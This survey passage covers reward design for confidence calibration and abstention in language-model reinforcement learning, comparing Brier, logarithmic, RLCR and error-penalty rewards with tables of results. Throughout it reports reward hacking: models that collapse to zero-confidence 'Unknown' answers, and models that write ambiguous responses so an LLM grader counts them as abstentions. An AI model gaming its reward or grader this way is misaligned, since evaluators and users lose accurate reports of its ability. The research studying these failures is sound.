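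| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| With doubled Brier term | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

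On DeepMath-103K, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost nothing. On the modified HotpotQA, the model was more likely to give up on hard questions. With the doubled Brier term, it lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. With the logarithmic score, it lost 68% and 90%. In percentage points, the logarithmic score reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where accuracy had been higher to begin with. The doubled Brier term did less harm, as expected from its lower break-even point. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0.

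On the fourth dataset, ordinary HotpotQA with all the paragraphs present, the two unsafe rewards lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

The theory does not fully explain the results on DeepMath-103K. Under the theory, a model should still attempt questions it is likely to get right, and there were presumably many of these among the easy questions, where accuracy was 53% under the correctness-only reward. The model seems to have started giving up on hard questions and then done the same on easy ones. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs, but they warn that selective hacking could go unnoticed if overall accuracy still rises during training.

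Damani and colleagues did not see hacking when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the logarithmic score on their modified version of HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score, and ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.03. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and model size. However, every test question kept both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so the test could have missed cases where the model gave up on questions with missing information.

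Models collapse much more reliably without any reward for correctness. Training with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone brought accuracy close to zero on all four of Tan and colleagues' datasets. Damani and colleagues got the same result on HotpotQA with the Brier score alone, although they started from a model they had already trained for correctness. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

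### Keeping right answers ahead of wrong ones

One remedy is to limit the penalty for a right answer given with low confidence. For the logarithmic score, this requires both a floor on confidence and a smaller weight on the score. Tan and colleagues' models output their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which a program converted to a value between 1/202 and 201/202. The floor alone did not help, because at a confidence of 1/202 a right answer still received a reward of 1 − ln 202, or about −4.3, while a wrong one received almost 0.

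Dividing the logarithmic term by ln 202, about 5.3, raises the reward for that right answer to exactly 0, just above the reward for a wrong one. With this change, accuracy on hard DeepMath questions was 42.6%, and the model showed no sign of hacking on any dataset. Limiting confidences to whole numbers has little effect on calibration. Tan and colleagues prove that under a proper rule, either the nearest allowed value above the true probability or the nearest one below it is always a best choice.

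Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, went further and guaranteed a margin between right and wrong answers. They trained agents, here language models that search Wikipedia before answering. They were concerned that RLCR has no such margin at zero confidence, which makes failing with low confidence a safe option. Their margin-separated reward is

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one,

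where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

If both weights equal β, the rule is proper and an honest model earns p + βp² on average. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds at least 0.1 to that average, compared with 0.01 under RLCR. If the weights differ, the rule is not proper. For example, if β₂ is twice β₁, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 33% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

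The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier term | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The last two rewards gave similar results, as expected, since with equal weights of one half the margin-separated reward is 1.5 times the reward with a third of the Brier term. Both protected accuracy, but the agents remained badly overconfident. RLCR's much better calibration is partly misleading, because a wrong answer with zero confidence adds nothing to the calibration error. Xuan and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as reward hacking.

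Tan and colleagues' theorem implies, though, that RLCR's reward is safe, and in their runs with the same model the reward never lowered accuracy by much more than two percentage points. The difference may be due partly to RLCR's weak incentive on questions that a model rarely gets right, and partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which drives confidences to extremes. On all three of Xuan and colleagues' test sets, the RLCR agent's ECE and Brier score were identical to three decimals, as they would be if almost every stated confidence were 0 or 1.

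The damage also varied between models. With Qwen3-4B, RLCR reduced accuracy on Natural Questions from 45.7% to 28.5%, while the margin-separated reward left it nearly unchanged at 45.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.2% with RLCR and to 69.3% with the margin-separated reward. On HotpotQA, however, the 7B model lost six percentage points with RLCR and gained two with the margin-separated reward.

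### Fixing the answer before scoring the confidence

Another solution is to keep the calibration reward from influencing the answer at all. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) does this with the logarithmic score. The model first answers the question. The program then treats the question and answer as fixed text, and the model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.

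The reward is the logarithm of q, the confidence converted to a probability, if the answer is right, and the logarithm of 1 − q if it is wrong. The program keeps q slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties, and rescales the rewards to between −1 and 1. A reply in the wrong format receives a penalty of 3.

The training algorithm, PPO, updates the model only on the confidence tokens. The answer's chance of being right is already settled at that point, so the model can increase its reward only by stating that chance more accurately. The method therefore needs no bonus for correctness.

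Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA, without supporting documents. They counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. Training took seven days on one GPU.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
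| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly stated confidences of 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards it used a much wider range, and ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023. Accuracy did not change, even though the training altered weights that also produce the answers. The trained probe is a separate classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. It was about as well calibrated as the trained model but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

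The method also worked on questions with several right answers. On QAMPARI, a dataset of such questions, ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.695, while accuracy went from 25.5% to 24.8%.

Results for other models on TriviaQA were more mixed. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two Qwen models still separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of about 0.9. Accuracy fell most for Llama-3.1-8B, by less than two percentage points.

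If the answer is held fixed, the reward can't teach the model to answer better. Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach on HotpotQA. They started from their correctness-trained model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

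### Tilting confidence up or down

Some safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues arranged several safe rewards on a spectrum, with the correctness-only reward, which penalizes neither, at one end and the Brier-log hybrid at the other. The hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It behaves like half of RLCR's reward at low confidence and like the logarithmic score at high confidence. RLCR is in the middle, between two families of rewards called Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k. A larger k moves a reward further from RLCR.

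The table shows how much reward a model loses on average by misstating its confidence by 0.2 on an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

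The differences come from the sizes of the bets. The hybrid's bets grow as confidence approaches 1, so overstating confidence means taking large losing bets. The Overconfidence rewards place their largest bets near 0, so overstating confidence carries only a small penalty.

A perfect optimizer would show no bias, because all of these rewards except the correctness-only one have their unique maximum at the true probability. But a model in training misses that probability by varying amounts, so it earns more reward by erring in the direction with the smaller penalty.

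The results mostly matched the predicted order. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was most overconfident with the correctness-only reward and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000. It was well calibrated with RLCR's reward and with the hybrid. Other datasets and models showed similar trends, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where the model often failed to follow the required format. The results do not isolate the effect of the tilt, because Overconfidence-1000 also penalizes every kind of miscalibration very weakly, which could by itself leave a model overconfident.

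A reward that strongly favors caution can also lower accuracy. With the hybrid, accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy questions and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones, even though the reward passes the test for safety. One likely reason is that the hybrid gives little reward for attempting difficult questions. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under the correctness-only reward. On the other datasets, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points with the hybrid.

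## Penalties for wrong answers and the confidence thresholds they imply

A model can also decline to answer when it is uncertain. Penalizing wrong answers encourages this, while rewarding only correctness does not.

Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention a, and a wrong answer −λ. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ,

which is more than a when

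p > (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

This is the confidence threshold. Most work sets a to 0, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Average reward for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

To set a confidence threshold of t, a developer sets the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). The penalty rises steeply with the threshold, reaching 99 at a threshold of 99%.

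Other rewards have the same threshold, t. One gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t, 0 and −t instead. These rewards differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which don't matter if t is fixed but matter a lot if one training run mixes several thresholds.

An error penalty sets a single threshold t, so the choice between answering and abstaining depends only on whether the model's chance of being right is above or below t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate this chance accurately. The incentive to improve is also uneven. With a penalty of 1, a model that abstains properly earns 0 on a question whether its chance of being right is 10% or 40%, so it gains no reward by improving from 10% to 40%.

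### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because the tests that developers care about reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with factual errors.

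"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the scoring rule in each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

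If a test penalizes errors by an unstated amount, a model that answers more readily scores better when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more readily scores better when it is high. If the question states the penalty, a single model can score best at every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold the penalty implies, and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

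A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tests whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The test used 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark.

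| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the fix | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The fix lowered ordinary accuracy for every model but raised every score under the stated penalty. It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was 0, although in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

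Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to real use. They also accept that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers and degrees of error. They argue that how much an error matters depends on the user and the situation, and that stating a penalty, even an arbitrary one, at least makes the scoring unambiguous.

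One could instead ask models to state their confidence and then measure their calibration error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence, as in confidence reward hacking. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

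A more serious problem is that models may not act on a penalty they are told about. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. No model ever abstained on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, and abstention stayed near zero on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one case DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number. Some models responded clearly to the penalties, but only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate there rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100.

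The newer models in the *Nature* test responded to stated penalties. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, telling the models about it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than never answering. These results support the proposal as a test, since it exposes overconfidence that plain accuracy hides, but they also suggest that the instruction alone is not enough.

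What AI companies have published about penalizing errors mostly concerns evaluation and intended behavior. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, implying a threshold of 50%. They also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

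### Training at a fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each penalty λ, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

The first experiments used Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie. Without a penalty, the model answered nearly everything and was right 84% of the time. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 10 for wrong answers were right 95%, 97% and over 99% of the time when they answered. They abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

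High penalties made training unstable. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and then fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on everything. Recovering from that is hard, because the model learns nothing from a group of responses that are all abstentions.

They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

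| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. A penalty of 10 lowered that share by about 26 points. To see whether the models abstained on the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the same problems to the model trained without a penalty. It solved 34% of the problems on which the penalty-1 model usually abstained, and 75% of those on which the penalty-10 model usually abstained. Both figures are below the corresponding thresholds of 50% and 91%, so abstaining was the right choice on average.

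On medical questions, which the small Qwen3-1.7B got right only half the time, higher penalties led the model to answer few of them. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% with 87% accuracy, and with a penalty of 10, it answered almost none.

A program can apply the same rule to a model trained with RLCR by discarding every answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. With perfect calibration and the same answers, the two methods would make identical decisions. On MATH, RLCR's average reward was slightly higher with no penalty and 1.5 points lower with a penalty of 1, on a scale where a right answer earns 100. With a penalty of 10, it was 18.6 points lower because the program discarded 55% of the model's answers.

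Part of this gap may arise because the model states its confidence in round numbers. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 barely changed the RLCR results, but raising it to 0.909 discarded another 41% of the answers, many of which may have had a stated confidence of 0.9. RLCR needs only one trained model for all penalties, whereas Reinforced Hesitation needs one for each.

Mohamadi and colleagues combined several models by sending each problem to the most cautious one first and passing it to the next whenever a model abstained. On MATH, this got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 responses from the model trained without a penalty. Leaving that model out of the sequence reduced errors from 10.0% to 6.9%, while right answers fell only from 90.0% to 88.5%.

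### Training on a stated threshold

A single model that adjusts to whatever threshold the user states would be more convenient. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they drew a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and penalized errors by t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on math problems and tested it on the AIME 2024 math competition.

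The model learned to abstain, but its rates of abstention and error were almost the same for every threshold t. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and its accuracy there was often lower than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to the reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar but milder result. They drew penalties from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated them in the prompt. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

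They give a reason why training can stall there. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward depends only on the average penalty, so it is in effect trained with a fixed penalty equal to that average. An average penalty of 3.6 implies a confidence threshold of 78%. The same argument could explain the excessive abstention in Wu and colleagues' experiment. When t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one penalty in ten is above 9, one in a hundred is above 99, and the average is infinite. A model that ignores t would therefore do best by abstaining unless it is certain.

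The version of the reward with values 1 − t, 0 and −t avoids these extremes. If t is drawn uniformly, a model that ignores it faces an average threshold of only 50%. Later work also suggests that stated thresholds do not inherently cause this failure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) introduces RLEC, a method that gives fine-grained control over the confidence target without an external program to decide when to answer. It also largely preserves the model's general abilities.

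### Averaging over all thresholds

Wu and colleagues solved the problem by removing the threshold from the prompt. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and a program calculates the reward at every threshold t, counting the response as an answer if q is at least t and as an abstention if not. To keep the rewards bounded, they rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The threshold is still t, because an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns when p is greater than t.

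Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 at every threshold below q, for a total of q. At the thresholds above q the model abstains, which contributes the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, or q − q². The sum is 2q − q². For a wrong answer the first part is −q instead, and the sum is −q². With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases are

reward = 2qc − q² = c − (q − c)².

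RLCR's reward for each response is exactly the average reward over all thresholds, so there is no noise from drawing thresholds at random. A user can still choose any threshold afterwards, and the program applies it to the stated confidence.

Weighting the thresholds differently produces other scoring rules.

| Thresholds and scale | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Even weights, rescaled rewards | 2q − q² | −q² |
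| Even weights, original penalties t/(1 − t) | q | q + ln(1 − q) |
| One threshold t, original penalty | 1 if q ≥ t, otherwise 0 | −t/(1 − t) if q ≥ t, otherwise 0 |

The second row is the Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes overconfidence heavily because, without rescaling, its penalties at high thresholds are very large. The third row is again a fixed penalty, which provides no incentive to distinguish between two confidences on the same side of the threshold.

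Tan and colleagues prove that every reward built this way with nonnegative weights passes their safety test. At zero confidence the program abstains at every threshold, so right and wrong answers receive the same reward, which is just enough to pass. Conversely, every reward that passes is such an average plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each confidence threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasizes users who always want an answer and users who tolerate almost no errors. This gives a logarithmic score. They cut the weights off just short of 0 and 1 and scaled the score to between −1 and 1, which makes it safe to use as a reward and nearly identical to the scaled logarithmic reward that worked for Tan and colleagues.

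### Results on competition mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They also asked several much larger models for their confidence, without training them. Their version of ECE smooths over neighboring confidences instead of using bins. The last column is the logarithm of the factor by which abstention improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds.

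| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.084 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 | 0.101 |
| Evenly weighted thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.802 |
| Logarithmic weighting | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 0.179 | 1.097 |
| PPO critic's value | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 | 1.202 |
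| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 0.387 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.207 |

Training a small model on evenly weighted thresholds reduced ECE by about two thirds compared with a correctness-only reward, without lowering accuracy. GPT-5 solved far more problems than the small model and had a similar ECE, but its confidence was little help in telling which of its answers were right. Assigning 68% confidence to all of GPT-5's answers would give a Brier score of 0.218, hardly worse than its actual score of 0.208. For the small model, a constant forecast would score 0.239, while the model's own confidence scored 0.161. The comparison favors the small model because it had been trained on competition math with a reward for calibration.

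The easier AIME competitions suit a model of this size better.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AIME 2025 accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 70.5% | 0.223 | 0.877 | 60.8% | 0.301 | 0.886 |
| Evenly weighted thresholds | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.955 | 62.1% | 0.077 | 0.951 |
| Logarithmic weighting | 70.1% | 0.075 | 0.894 | 63.8% | 0.084 | 0.900 |
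| PPO critic's value | 70.2% | 0.070 | 0.909 | 62.7% | 0.042 | 0.938 |

Each competition has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points between the trained methods mean little. ECE is much lower than with the correctness-only reward in every case. The logarithmic version gained the most from abstaining on both competitions, as expected from a rule that emphasizes very cautious users. However, it separated right from wrong answers less well than uniform weighting did. It also used GRPO where the others used PPO, so the weighting may not be the only cause of these differences.

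PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward by minimizing the squared error of its prediction. When the reward depends only on correctness, this amounts to minimizing a Brier score, so the critic learns to predict the probability of success. Wu and colleagues used the critic's value at the last token of the response as the confidence estimate. Although this method adds no calibration reward, the critic had the best ECE and Brier score on BeyondAIME of any model they tested, including the largest ones.

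The critic makes the forecast instead of the model that answers, so the model also has no incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. But a developer has to keep and run the critic, which GRPO does not use. The critic's value predicts only whether the final answer will be right. In the middle of a solution, it fell when the model ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that had caused it, so it could not serve as a measure of confidence in individual steps. It also carried over to factual questions less well than stated confidence did.

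## Three-level rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors

With the simplest penalty for errors, a model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It maximizes its expected reward by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used this three-level reward as a baseline for a more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They sampled several answers to each arithmetic question from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and built preference pairs from them. If every answer was right, the pair ranked a right answer above a refusal. If only some were right, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and if none were, it ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used PPO to train the language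 model to score highly on it. The RLKF model answered 32% of test questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, compared with 28% and 32% for the model trained with the three-level reward.

The simple reward did much better in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combined it with GRPO. The paper was first released in September 2025 and published at ICML 2026.

### When abstention gains or loses probability

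Wei and colleagues contrast the three-level reward with a two-level one, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. GRPO can make abstention more or less likely, depending on the other responses in the group. The table shows the advantages in three possible groups of eight responses.

| Group | Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstain, 6 wrong | Two-level | – | 0 | 0 |
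| | Three-level | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 3 abstain, 4 wrong | Two-level | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| | Three-level | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 4 right, 3 abstain, 1 wrong | Two-level | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Three-level | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

Under GRPO, the two-level reward has the same effect as the usual correctness-only reward of 1 or 0, so training can only make abstention less likely. In Wei and colleagues' training runs, abstention soon fell to almost zero.

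With the three-level reward, a group's average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention earns 0, so training makes it more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones and less likely in the opposite case. Wei and colleagues describe every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, but the middle group in the table is an exception. Over training, abstention did become rarer in groups with a right answer and more common in groups without one.

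Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the three-level reward has the same threshold of one half for easy and hard questions. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of right answers among the group's attempts. This term is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so it strengthens the existing incentive to abstain below the threshold and answer above it, but doesn't move the threshold. On a benchmark of questions that a model should often decline, TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. The comparison used one training run per method, and results this close to an even split could easily be due to chance.

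### Fewer errors and fewer right answers

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. They tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. A larger language model compared the answers with reference answers. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents in the prompt.

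| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 27.6% | 35.4% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Two-level, with bonus for abstaining on unknown questions | 50.0% | 11.7% | 38.3% |
| Three-level reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Three-level, with the same bonus | 42.1% | 39.0% | 18.9% |

Compared with two-level training, TruthRL reduced errors by 28.9 percentage points and right answers by 7.8 points. On net, about one in five of the added abstentions replaced a right answer. This is a good trade if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who values a right answer more than 3.7 times as much as avoiding an error would prefer the two-level model.

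The drop in correct answers varied a lot between benchmarks. On CRAG, correct answers fell only from 60.3% to 56.6%, while errors halved. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four, correct answers fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and errors from 73.7% to 15.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a larger average drop in correct answers, from 47.9% to 37.6%, while its errors fell from 50.1% to 14.6%.

The bonus in the table applies to questions the model doesn't seem to know the answer to. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. On these questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1. The bonus brought back some abstention under the two-level reward, which otherwise never favors it. Under the three-level reward, it only reduced the number of right answers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels,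 which stay fixed while the model learns during training. If the model learns the answer to a question marked as unknown, the rule still penalizes it for answering correctly.

The results also depend heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to grade answers during training, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of unexpected wording lowers the expected reward for answering, so abstaining has the higher expected reward on too many questions.

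Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that when a language model grades responses as right, wrong or abstaining, the model being trained learns to write ambiguous responses. The grader may count such a response as right if it contains the answer and as an abstention if it does not, so the trained model avoids the penalty for errors. The researchers prevented this by first using a program to detect phrases such as "I don't know", then sending only the remaining responses to the grader.

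### Changing the reward for abstaining

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. The two-level reward is the case a = −1, where an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
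|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Each increase reduced errors, but with diminishing returns. Going from −1 to −0.5 lowered the error rate by 12.6 points and the rate of correct answers by 2.6 points, while going from 0 to 0.5 lowered them by 3.6 and 6.1 points, respectively.

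Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for an abstention, a, is 0. But they judge models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when a = 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with a = 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with a = 0 scores 49.2.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in smaller models. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four options. Their test set had only about 100 questions.

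| Reward for abstaining | Granite: right | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 0% | 50.8% | 60.6% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 7% | 46.4% | 60.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 15% | 78% | 6% | 55.7% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 48% | 41% | 10.3% |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, the threshold is 25%, which is also the chance of guessing right among four options, so a model has no reason to abstain. Higher rewards affected the two models very differently, and their starting accuracy explains much of the difference. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, so answering all of them would earn about −0.06 per question. That is worse than always abstaining when the abstention reward is 0 or 0.3, but better when it is −0.25. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering every question would earn it 0.35 per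 question, which is better than always abstaining at every reward in the table.

With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right. With a reward of 0.3, it answered none.

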